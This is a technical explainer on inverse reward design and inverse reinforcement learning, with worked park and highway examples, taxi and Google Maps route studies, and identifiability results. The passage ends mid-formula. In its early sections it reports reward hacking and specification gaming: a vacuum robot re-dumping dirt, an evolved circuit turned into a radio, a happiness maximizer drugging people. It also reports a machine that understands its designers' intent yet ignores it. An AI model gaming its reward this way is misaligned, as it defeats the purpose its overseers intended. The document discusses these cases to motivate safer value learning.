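# Inverse Reward Design and Learning Human Preferences from Observation

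## The proposal: learn what people want instead of writing it down

Inverse reward design is an AI technique for inferring what a designer wanted from the objective the designer wrote. It belongs to a family of methods that learn human preferences from observation, estimating people's goals from what they do or have written. In most AI systems, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or course of action, and the machine looks for the behavior with the largest total. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of learning the goal instead. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he calls the usual arrangement the standard model and argues that it fails outside the laboratory because there is very little chance that anyone can write down the whole objective correctly.

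### A lawn in the way

Suppose a robot delivers parcels across a park. Its designer wants quick deliveries, so the reward function gives minus one for every minute the trip takes and has no term for crossing grass. The paved path takes ten minutes, and cutting across the lawn saves 0.02 minutes, a little over a second, for each metre of grass.

A planner that compares only paved routes will never cross the lawn, so the missing grass term does no harm. A stronger planner considers every route across the park. A route with g metres of grass has a written reward of −10 + 0.02g, which rises with g, so the best route by that measure crosses as much grass as possible. If that is 100 metres, the trip takes eight minutes. Now suppose the park's owner would accept 0.04 minutes of delay to spare each metre of grass. The reward becomes −10 + 0.02g − 0.04g, or −10 − 0.02g, and the best route has no grass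 at all. The formula with the grass term is the true reward, and the one the designer wrote is a proxy reward.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, makes the general point that a system optimizing over n variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares this to the linear programming theorem that a linear quantity, maximized under linear constraints, always reaches its maximum at a corner of the space of possibilities. The theorem covers the lawn problem, which is linear, but for messier problems Soares offers only an intuitive analogy.

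The word "often" is accurate here, because an omission does damage when the thing left out trades off against what the machine maximizes. If grass slowed the robot down, the same careless reward would protect the lawn. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that Russell's claim is likely to hold when a system drives some variable to an unusual level, and less clearly holds when the variables only need to take plausible values. The title suggests, though, that holding a quantity steady can also be dangerous.

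The ruined lawn is a side effect, meaning a change to something the reward function does not mention. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that a designer has to specify both what to do and the much larger set of things not to do. They point out that people forget the prohibitions because the world around them already satisfies them. People rarely think about a lawn that is in good order. Omissions in real systems can be more mundane. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind. The car was following its programmers' instruction to avoid moving objects.

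Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the machine scores well on exactly what the reward measures but defeats its purpose. The textbook example is a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. Soares recounts a real case from 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used an algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit on physical hardware. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

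Adding a term for grass works for one lawn, but Soares argues that patching fails as a general policy. Soares's example is an early suggestion, since withdrawn, to train a system to recognize signs of human happiness and then produce as many as possible. Such a system would mass-produce cheap smiling puppets. If its designers required real humans, it would drug them, and if they also banned drugs, it would find another way into the brain's pleasure centers, because it would still be maximizing the number of happiness signs.

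Soares argues that a very intelligent machine might understand what its designers meant and still not act on it, just as people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraception anyway. That seems right, but if a machine can work out what people want, engineers can try to build one whose job is to act on that knowledge.

### The mathematics of inferring a goal

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (where the robot is, what it carries), actions (turn left, drive on), transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such step. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes, or how likely each action is, in each state. The best policy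 maximizes the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the next, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A reward can be much simpler than the behavior it produces. Russell gives the example of backgammon in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, while the value of a mid-game position is an average over all the dice rolls still to come. This is why inferring a reward from behavior is appealing. If a short rule generates what a person does, it is better to learn the rule than a list of the person's actions, because the rule also applies in situations where nobody has watched that person act.

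To make the search manageable, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is something measurable and each w is how much that feature counts. In the park, the features are minutes and metres of grass, and the owner's weights are −1 and −0.04. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt this form for tasks like driving, where a person can show the right trade-offs far more easily than state them. They assume the features are known. If grass is not on the list, a machine can't learn a weight for it, however long it watches people walk.

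It also needs a model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that no algorithm can get from behavior to reward without one, and that the real relation between human preferences and human behavior is very complex. The crudest model has people always taking the best option. Then a single stroll across the lawn would prove that the walker places little or no value on grass, when the walker may simply have been on the phone. The usual repair is to treat people as Boltzmann-rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones:

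P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

The sum runs over all the available options b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. Suppose a walker shares the owner's weights, so the path is worth −10 and the lawn −8 − 4 = −12. With β = 1, the chance of taking the path is e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), about 88%. The odds are 7.4 to 1, and each further unit of difference in value multiplies them by e, roughly 2.7. Raising β to 2 increases the chance of taking the path to 98%, while at β = 0 the walker chooses at random.

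Bayesian updating uses this formula to infer the reward from the choice. Suppose the robot starts with two candidate rewards, each at 50%. Either the walker minds grass, with the weights above, or does not mind it, which makes the lawn worth −8 against the path's −10. A walker who minds grass takes the path 88% of the time, and one who does not takes it 12% of the time. When the robot sees the walker take the path, it multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that choice under that reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probability that the walker minds grass rises from 50% to 88%, and if the same walker takes the path again, it rises to 98%. These updated probabilities are called the posterior.

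Even this toy example has two limits. A candidate reward function that starts at probability zero stays there, whatever anyone does. The formula also depends only on the product of β and R, so a careful person who minds grass slightly and a careless one who minds it a lot can behave identically. In that case, no amount of watching them cross this park will tell us which is which.

### Russell's three principles

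Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, condensed the proposal into three principles, meant to guide researchers rather than to be programmed into a machine as laws. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." A machine built this way would value its own survival only as a means of being useful. It also would not adopt the tastes of the people it studies. In the earlier essay, Russell notes that a robot watching its owner in the morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, but should not come to want coffee itself.

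Russell uses "preference" in a very broad sense. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, you could say which life you prefer or that you are indifferent. Your preferences are whatever would determine your answer, and they cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. The 2022 essay uses the more technical phrase "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. The earlier essay used the term human "values". *Human Compatible* drops the word because readers tend to associate it with morality, while Russell means anything a person finds desirable, such as pizza.

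The second principle is that the machine "is initially uncertain about what those preferences are". If a person shouts at it to stop, it has a reason to listen that a machine certain of its objective would lack, because the shout is evidence of what the person wants.

According to the third principle, "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Behavior covers choices of every kind, and Russell lists inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and even social structures. He adds that a preference that had no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. Under this definition, a preference that would show only in a choice nobody has yet faced still counts as real, but it leaves no trace in the record a machine can study. When the data show no sign of a preference, people may be indifferent, or they may never have faced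 the relevant choice.

An obvious worry is that machines will learn human vices along with human preferences. Russell answers with the example of a corrupt official who takes bribes because his salary doesn't cover his children's university fees. A machine that studies him should conclude that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for a way to help that harms nobody else. This answer works because the bribery is a means to an end, so it doesn't extend to people who actively want others to suffer. Russell concedes that machines may need to treat those people differently.

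### Where the idea came from

Economists inferred preferences from behavior long before computer scientists did. If a shopper buys tea when coffee costs the same, the purchase reveals a preference for tea, whatever the shopper might say in a survey. Paul Samuelson based the theory of consumer demand on this idea in 1938, and it was later called "revealed preference". Later economists applied it to decisions that unfold over time. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the AI version as roughly the same idea.

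Russell's three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), written for a conference on learning theory, brought the problem into AI. It drew on economics, citing Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on estimating firms' demand for labor and a 1994 article in which John Rust asked whether people really plan optimally. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* offered three algorithms for the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a reward that accounts for given behavior, whereas reinforcement learning finds behavior that suits a given reward. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems optimize, but not yet to control powerful machines.

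In 2014, according to Quanta Magazine, Russell was riding the metro while on sabbatical in Paris when it struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense the overall quality of human experience. That left open how a machine could know what this required. Some months later, he discussed IRL with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, and realized that a machine that does not know what people prefer could use something like IRL to find out. At Berkeley, Russell and colleagues developed this idea into cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called the assistance game, in which a human and a machine are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows at the start.

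Russell gives a partial mathematical justification for why a field so used to uncertainty about the world had ignored uncertainty about the goal. If no further evidence can arrive, an uncertain goal is equivalent to its average. A robot that is 50–50 about the grass can use a weight of −0.02 per metre, find the lawn and the path tied at −10, and choose at random. This reasoning fails as soon as the robot can learn something before it sets off, because it may then do better to wait for another walker, or ask. A robot with a fixed weight of −0.02 has no reason to do either. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says more bluntly that researchers, himself included, carried the picture of humans pursuing objectives over to machines and never really examined it.

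### What counts as evidence

The park offers an example of each kind of evidence a machine could use:

- People's own actions: a walker goes the long way round.
- A written reward: the designer wrote down minutes and nothing else, perhaps while picturing a car park, where there was no grass to mention.
- A correction: the gardener steers the robot back onto the path, or switches it off.
- The state of the world: hundreds of people pass every day and could save two minutes, yet the lawn has no worn track across it.
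- A comparison: someone looks at two planned routes on a screen and picks one.
- Text: a sign beside the path, or an angry email about wheel marks.

The Bayesian step is the same for every kind of evidence, provided the machine has a model of the choice behind it. The gardener chose between stepping in and standing by, and the designer chose among the reward functions that came to mind. If the model of that choice is wrong, more data of the same kind can make the machine more confident in the wrong answer. The following cases cover each kind of evidence, starting with the routes drivers choose.

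## Learning route preferences from drivers' trips

Road networks suit inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) unusually well. The states are road segments, the actions are turns, and the map shows where each turn leads. Drivers have also left records of a great many trips in which they traded time against distance, hills and awkward junctions. An IRL algorithm for routes needs the map, a list of features for each segment and a set of recorded trips. It starts with a guess at the weight drivers give each feature, computes the routes a driver with those weights would take, compares them with the recorded routes, and changes the weights to shrink the difference. It then repeats this with the new weights. Planning takes up most of the computing time because every change to the weights means replanning every trip.

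### Two choices, two weights

Suppose a highway (20 minutes, 15 km) and a back road (30 minutes, 10 km) join two towns, and 80% of drivers take the highway. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula makes the logarithm of the odds equal to the difference in reward between the roads. If a minute costs the driver a and a kilometre costs b, then

10a − 5b = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

That is one equation with two unknowns. It fits a driver who ignores distance (a = 0.139, b = 0) and a driver who minds both (a = 0.64, b = 1). A million more trips between these towns would make the estimate of the 80% more precise but leave the weights as uncertain as before.

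Suppose that between two other towns the highway saves only 5 minutes, still adds 5 km, and attracts half the drivers. The logarithm of even odds is zero, so 5a − 5b = 0 and a = b. Putting that into the first equation gives 5a = 1.39, so a and b are both about 0.28. These weights also predict choices nobody has observed. If a third highway saves 10 minutes and adds 12 km, about 36% of drivers should take it.

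The second choice helped because its ratio of minutes to kilometres was different. A highway that saved 20 minutes and added 10 km would only have doubled the first equation. The model predicts that 94% of drivers would take that highway. Checking this prediction would be a useful test of the Boltzmann formula but would add no information about the weights.

### Finding a reward that fits

Ng and Russell started with a simpler case, in which the driver always takes the best option. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* first describes every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. In each state, the action the driver takes must lead to at least as much total reward as any alternative. These conditions are inequalities that are linear in the reward, so a standard linear programming routine can search for a solution.

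A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the constraints, so Ng and Russell look for the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the largest margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions that make this workable. A cap on the reward stops the margin from growing without limit, and a penalty on the reward's total size favors rewards that are zero in most states. Both are conventions, and the driver's behavior gives no reason to choose them over others.

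In 2004, Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true weights. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total reward of a policy depends only on its feature totals. Drivers between the first two towns average 22 minutes and 14 km. Any policy with the same averages earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A near match is nearly as good: if the two sets of totals are within a distance ε of each other, the rewards differ by at most ε, provided the weights do not exceed a fixed size. The algorithm finds such a match as follows:

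1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the person's totals beat those of every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

A machine can then pick one policy from the collection at random at the start of each trip. If it picks each policy with the right probability, its average totals come within ε of the person's.

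To test the algorithm, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles. One style avoided collisions above all, and another hit as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the algorithm's driving matched all five styles. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the violent one. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any in the way. The collision weight for that style was +0.009, which slightly rewards crashes even though the driver was indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees performance in the environment where the matching took place, but guarantees nothing about the weights. The performance guarantee is enough for a machine that will stay in that environment.

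### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

With more than two roads, many different mixtures of routes have the same average minutes and kilometres. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. It therefore adds no preference that the averages do not require. That mixture turns out to be the Boltzmann formula applied to whole routes:

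P(route) = exp(w · f(route)) / Z

Here f(route) lists the route's feature totals, w · f(route) is their weighted sum, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible routes. The best weights are those that make the recorded trips most probable, so the algorithm maximizes the log-likelihood

L(w) = Σ log P(recorded route)

The gradient of L, the direction in which L rises fastest, is the recorded feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. The two are equal where L is highest, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again. When each action has only one possible outcome, as a turn on a map does, every local maximum of L is also a global maximum.

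For the first pair of towns, with both weights at zero, the model splits drivers evenly and predicts averages of 25 minutes and 12.5 km. The recorded averages are 22 and 14, so the gradient is −3 for minutes and +1.5 for kilometres. Following the gradient until it reaches zero gives weights of −0.11 per minute and +0.055 per kilometre. The model now predicts the 80% exactly, but the positive weight on distance implies that drivers enjoy longer routes. Adding the trips between the second pair of towns moves both weights to −0.28.

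A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backward from the destination, computing for each road segment the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. The researchers then work forward from the origin, using these probabilities to calculate how much traffic each segment would carry.

The earlier Bayesian IRL method (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) computes a posterior over reward functions and applies the Boltzmann formula at each turn. This can distort the probabilities of whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road. Choosing turn by turn gives the third route 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third.

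Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The Pittsburgh road network had more than 300,000 segments, but the reward had 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the maximum-entropy model predicted routes that shared an average of 78.8% of their distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route. It also beat the turn-by-turn model, but by only one or two percentage points.

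The learned weights also make it possible to guess where a driver is going. A cab heading west is unlikely to be bound for anywhere in the east, because that route would score very poorly under those weights. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper by the same team, predicted drivers' next turns and destinations as well as their routes.

### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to the world's road network, a problem with 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, all taken over two weeks from users who had navigation switched on. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments. The features included predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit.

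Learning a reward has a practical advantage here over copying the drivers' turns. The correct turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy needs a separate set of instructions for every destination on the map, while a reward needs only one number for each link in the network. Google can compute those numbers once and then use an ordinary route-finding program to plan each trip.

The new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, combines two models of a driver. For the next H steps, the imagined driver weighs all possible routes, as in the maximum-entropy model. Beyond that, the driver follows the best route, which takes little computation to find. Setting H to infinity gives maximum-entropy IRL, H = 1 gives Bayesian IRL, and H = 0 gives an older method that considers only the best route. The researchers got their most accurate results with H = 10, and training was 70% faster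 than with the maximum-entropy method. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering nearby options in detail and approximating the rest.

The main measure of route quality was the share of trips for which the suggested route exactly matched the driver's. The baseline was the fastest route, with penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a relative improvement of about 16%. The study's other headline figure, a 24% relative improvement, is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in only nine test cities, where exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The average overlap between suggested and actual routes improved less, from 69% to 72% for cars worldwide.

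The new algorithm contributed very little of this accuracy. It beat the next-best IRL method by 0.23 percentage points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers, and chance could explain either gap (p = 0.051 and 0.122). The choice of reward model mattered much more, as the results for cars in the nine test cities show:

| Reward model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
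| IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| IRL, neural network using the features | 46.3% |
| IRL, one extra weight for every link | 49.3% |
| IRL, neural network and a weight for every link | 50.3% |

The last two models have about 360 million weights, almost every one tied to its own particular place. Barnes and colleagues looked at some of the largest weights and found mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a good route as private property because it had a gate, which is never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that stretch of road, which canceled the penalty for private property. The bonus is useful for navigation, but it makes up for an error in the map and has little to do with anyone's preferences. If someone corrected the map and left the bonus in place, the model could start sending people through the gate too often.

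Several ideas failed. The maximum-entropy calculation amounts to finding an eigenvector of a huge matrix, so the team tried Arnoldi iteration, a standard fast routine for that problem. It badly miscalculated the tiny values far from the destination, sometimes even making them negative. Solving another part of the calculation in a single step was faster only for networks of up to about 10,000 nodes. The maximum-entropy method failed when the cost of each link was too close to zero, because the number of long, looping routes then grows with length faster than their probabilities shrink, and Z becomes infinite. The team also rejected the easy option of re-ranking the five or so routes that Google Maps offered, because the route the driver took was often not among them.

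As of August 2026, this was still the largest published application of IRL, according to Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It is good evidence that IRL can predict a familiar kind of choice better than engineers' hand-tuned rules, but much weaker evidence that the learned rewards capture what drivers value. Nobody asked drivers whether they preferred the suggested routes. Everyone in the data was using navigation, so some drivers were presumably following Google's earlier suggestions, and the model would treat that as a preference. The researchers expect that some learned rewards do not reflect what users want, because bad trips remain in the data even after careful filtering. The 110 million trips also record only drivers' choices, so they leave out the views of people who live along popular shortcuts and may hate the traffic.

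### The same problem in economics

Economists had been solving much the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. John Rust, the second author of the survey, was one of the founders of the field. In their models, each driver always takes the best road, but the observer can't see all of the driver's reasons. The reward for an option is R + ε, where ε is the part the observer can't see, such as the value of dropping off a parcel on the back road. If ε follows the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, and is independent from one choice to the next, the share of people who choose each option follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. Rawat and Rust show that maximum-entropy IRL is almost the same model. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by studying driving, and tested its version on trips in a large Brazilian city.

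So we can't tell from the trips alone whether the 80% who take the highway are choosing a little randomly or have good reasons that nobody recorded.

IRL researchers mostly want the reward so they can build a machine that behaves well, while economists want it so they can predict what people would do if conditions changed. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the tax has varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, together with a higher one on gasoline, could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A perfect imitation of today's Danish car buyers would not have been enough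 to predict these effects, because the prediction requires the right reward, or at least one whose errors don't affect the result.

### What a rational driver cannot reveal

Drivers' rewards are harder to infer in one respect if the drivers are perfectly rational. If they all take the highway every time, we can infer only that 10a is at least 5b. Besides the all-zero reward, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists a second basic ambiguity for such drivers, which is that multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

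An 80–20 split rules out the zero reward, because indifferent drivers would split evenly. It also shows how strongly drivers prefer the highway, if the Boltzmann formula is right. But, as with the walkers in the park, we cannot separate the weights from β using the trips alone, because costs of 0.28 with β = 1 predict exactly the same choices as costs of 0.14 with β = 2.

A less obvious ambiguity is reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed in 1999. Give every state s any number h(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

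R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

On a road trip with γ = 1, the driver gains a place's h on arriving and loses it on leaving. Everything cancels except h at the destination minus h at the origin, which is the same for every route between the two. A driver who gains 5 units on entering the city center and loses 5 on leaving it will therefore take the same routes as one who is indifferent to the center.

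Counting the unknowns shows how large the gap is. Take a map with 1,000 junctions and three exits from each. A complete record of behavior supplies 2,000 independent numbers, since the third probability at each junction follows from the other two. The reward has 3,000. The missing 1,000 are the values of h, one for each junction. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given Boltzmann-rational policy π. In its simplest form, it is

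R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where E is the average over the states the action may lead to. Any set of numbers V will do, and each set gives a different reward that explains the behavior perfectly.

### When the road changes

Some of these ambiguities are harmless. Doubling every weight never changes which route is best on any map. The scale matters only when someone has to weigh the driver's reward against another person's, such as that of a resident who wants quiet. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step is also harmless if every option takes the same number of steps. But routes usually differ in their number of road segments, so a fixed penalty per segment favors routes with fewer segments. The Pittsburgh model learned such a penalty, equivalent to 1.4 seconds per segment.

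Whether shaping does harm depends on how the machine stores the reward. If h depends on the place where the driver actually arrives, it cancels on every map. *Inverse RL*, a set of notes on the theory, states the stronger theorem that such shaping terms are the only additions that preserve the best policy in every environment and for every original reward. But many algorithms learn a reward R(s, a) for taking an action in a state, and the shaping term then contains an average over the places where that action used to lead. Rawat and Rust point out that the term no longer cancels when the action starts to lead somewhere else.

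In the example of the two towns, setting every V to zero in the formula above makes the reward log π. Turning onto the highway is worth ln 0.8, or −0.22, and turning onto the back road is worth ln 0.2, or −1.61. Everything after the turn is worth zero, because there is nothing left to decide. This reward reproduces the drivers' behavior exactly. But if roadworks further along add 20 minutes to the highway, only about 1.5% of drivers would still choose it, given a true reward of −0.28 per minute and per kilometre. The log π reward still predicts 80%, because it has no term for travel time.

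A simulated four-legged robot had a similar problem in a 2018 experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine, which Rawat and Rust recount. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a controller from a popular imitation method failed completely. The researchers' own method learns a reward and a shaping term separately, then discards the shaping term. Using the remaining reward, the robot could learn a new, crawling gait. The proof that this separation works assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car could have the same problem if engineers learned its reward from city traffic and then used the car on country roads.

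Testing a learned reward in the environment where it was learned will not reveal the problem. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes comparing two reward functions directly, with a distance measure that ignores any differences that never affect the best policy. The comparison requires a known reward, so it is more useful for testing IRL algorithms in simulation than for checking what a machine has learned about real people.

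### Getting more out of the evidence

Watching the same people in different environments can remove the ambiguity. A shaping term that cancels on one map will usually not cancel on another, so a false reward that explains trips in one city will usually fail to explain them in another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that two sufficiently different environments determine a Boltzmann-rational agent's reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors in the same environment also work, for example if patient and impatient drivers share the same tastes.

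For a reward with d weighted features, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a precise test of whether two environments are "sufficiently different." The test treats the d weights and the values of the states in both environments as unknowns in one set of linear equations. If there are as many independent equations as unknowns, the weights have a single solution. The second pair of towns passed a small version of this test, and the highway that doubled both numbers would have failed it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), as reported by Rawat and Rust, show that with limited data the error in the reward also depends on how different the environments are, so two nearly identical cities may pass the test and still give a poor estimate.

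A machine might also choose the environments in which it observes people. In Villin's (2024) method, the machine assigns a probability to each candidate reward. It then looks for the environment where the best single policy would do worst, on average, compared with policies made for each candidate. It watches the person in that environment, updates the probabilities and chooses again. After the first pair of towns, for instance, the machine can't tell whether drivers like or dislike distance. It could find out by watching them choose between two roads that take equally long but differ in length. Nobody can rebuild a city to run such a test, but road closures and new tolls do change drivers' choices.

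Otherwise, the missing information has to come from assumptions. The Pittsburgh study assumed that only 22 features mattered, which reduced hundreds of thousands of possible unknowns to 22 but ignored anything not on the list. The 2025 paper on efficient identification assumes sparsity to choose among the rewards that fit. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. Lee and colleagues (2026), in a study that Rawat and Rust discuss, did this for readers of serial fiction by setting the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This let them separate a reader's enjoyment of the current chapter from the hope that the next would be better. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behavior perfectly but make false predictions about new situations.

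Most of these methods also assume that people know what their actions will lead to, so a perfectly rational driver who has never heard of a shortcut will seem to dislike it. When the reward is obvious, researchers can infer beliefs instead of preferences. A 2025 study of professional tennis players assumed that they wanted to win and inferred what they believed about their serves.

Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that even when more than one reward fits the data, certain predictions about new conditions are the same for all of them. A machine could, in principle, check for this before it acts and be cautious only where the predictions differ.

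## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

An engineer's choice of reward function reveals preferences, much as a driver's choice of road does. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with an example about an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice expects Rob to travel over dirt paths and grass, so she trains a vision system to recognize both. She then writes a reward that favors reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob comes to a patch of lava, which the vision system has never seen. The system gives the lava a meaningless label, the reward function turns the label into an arbitrary number, and Rob may drive straight in.

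Alice's reward was fine for the places she had in mind, which had only dirt and grass. In those places, a reward that penalizes lava produces exactly the same behavior as one that ignores it, so Rob can't conclude that Alice doesn't care about lava just because her reward leaves it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that Rob should read her reward function as a statement about good behavior in the environment she wrote it for. Inferring the true reward from that statement is called inverse reward design (IRD).

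"Inverse Reward Design" compares this to how people understand each other. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that some are not, although this does not follow logically, because a speaker who meant all of them would probably have said so. Just as the listener considers what else the speaker could have said, Rob has to consider what other reward functions Alice could have written and what each would have made Rob do.

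### The design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh and colleagues had already defined the forward problem in 2010. A reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward function, which the designer knows only implicitly;
- a world model, meaning a Markov decision process with the reward left out, which describes the training environment;
- the set of proxy rewards the designer could write;
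- an agent model, which gives the robot's behavior in the training environment for each proxy.

The designer's job is to pick the proxy reward that produces the best behavior, as scored by the true reward. Singh's group was interested in limited robots. For example, a robot that can plan only a few steps ahead may do better with a reward for reaching landmarks than with the true reward. In IRD, the designer is the limited one and may forget things when writing the reward.

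The inverse problem keeps the last three parts and adds the proxy the designer chose. The unknown is the true reward, and the answer is a posterior over a set of candidates. IRL has the same unknown but starts from behavior. To infer the true reward from the proxy, Rob needs an assumption about how designers choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the more true reward a proxy leads the robot to earn in the training environment, the more likely the designer is to choose it.

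### From a proxy to a posterior

Let w be a candidate for the true weights, p the proxy weights, and φ(p) the average feature totals when Rob follows p in the training environment. The true value of that behavior is w · φ(p). Treating the designer as Boltzmann-rational gives

P(p | w) = exp(β w · φ(p)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β w · φ(q))

where the sum runs over every proxy q that the designer could have written, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

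P(w | p) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ(p)) / Z(w)

The proxy's weights affect the result only through φ(p), the behavior they produce in training. If no route in the training environment crosses lava, the lava entry of φ is zero for every proxy. The lava weight is then multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z, so the proxy provides no evidence about it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. The posterior for the grass weight does change, because Rob could have crossed grass in training and Alice's proxy affected whether it did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted this result, because it leaves the robot unsure about exactly those things the designer had no occasion to consider.

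A small example shows the effect of Z. Suppose the training environment has a six-step dirt path and a four-step shortcut that crosses two cells of grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and Rob initially thinks it equally likely that Alice doesn't mind grass or that each cell of grass lowers her reward by another 2. The path's total reward is −6 in either case, while the shortcut's is −4 if she doesn't mind grass and −8 if she does. She writes a proxy that sends Rob along the path. If half the proxies she could have written would do that, then with β = 1 the probability that she minds grass rises to 88%. If nine-tenths of them would, it rises only to 64%, because she could easily have written such a proxy without caring about grass.

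Z also makes the calculation hard. Weights can take any value, so there are infinitely many proxies, and finding what Rob would do under each one means solving a planning problem. Z(w) has to be computed or approximated because it differs for each candidate w, unlike the normalizing constant in most Bayesian calculations, which is the same for every candidate and can be ignored.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies, plans a route for each, and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the behavior that the candidate w itself would produce. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

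Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · φ(route)))^β

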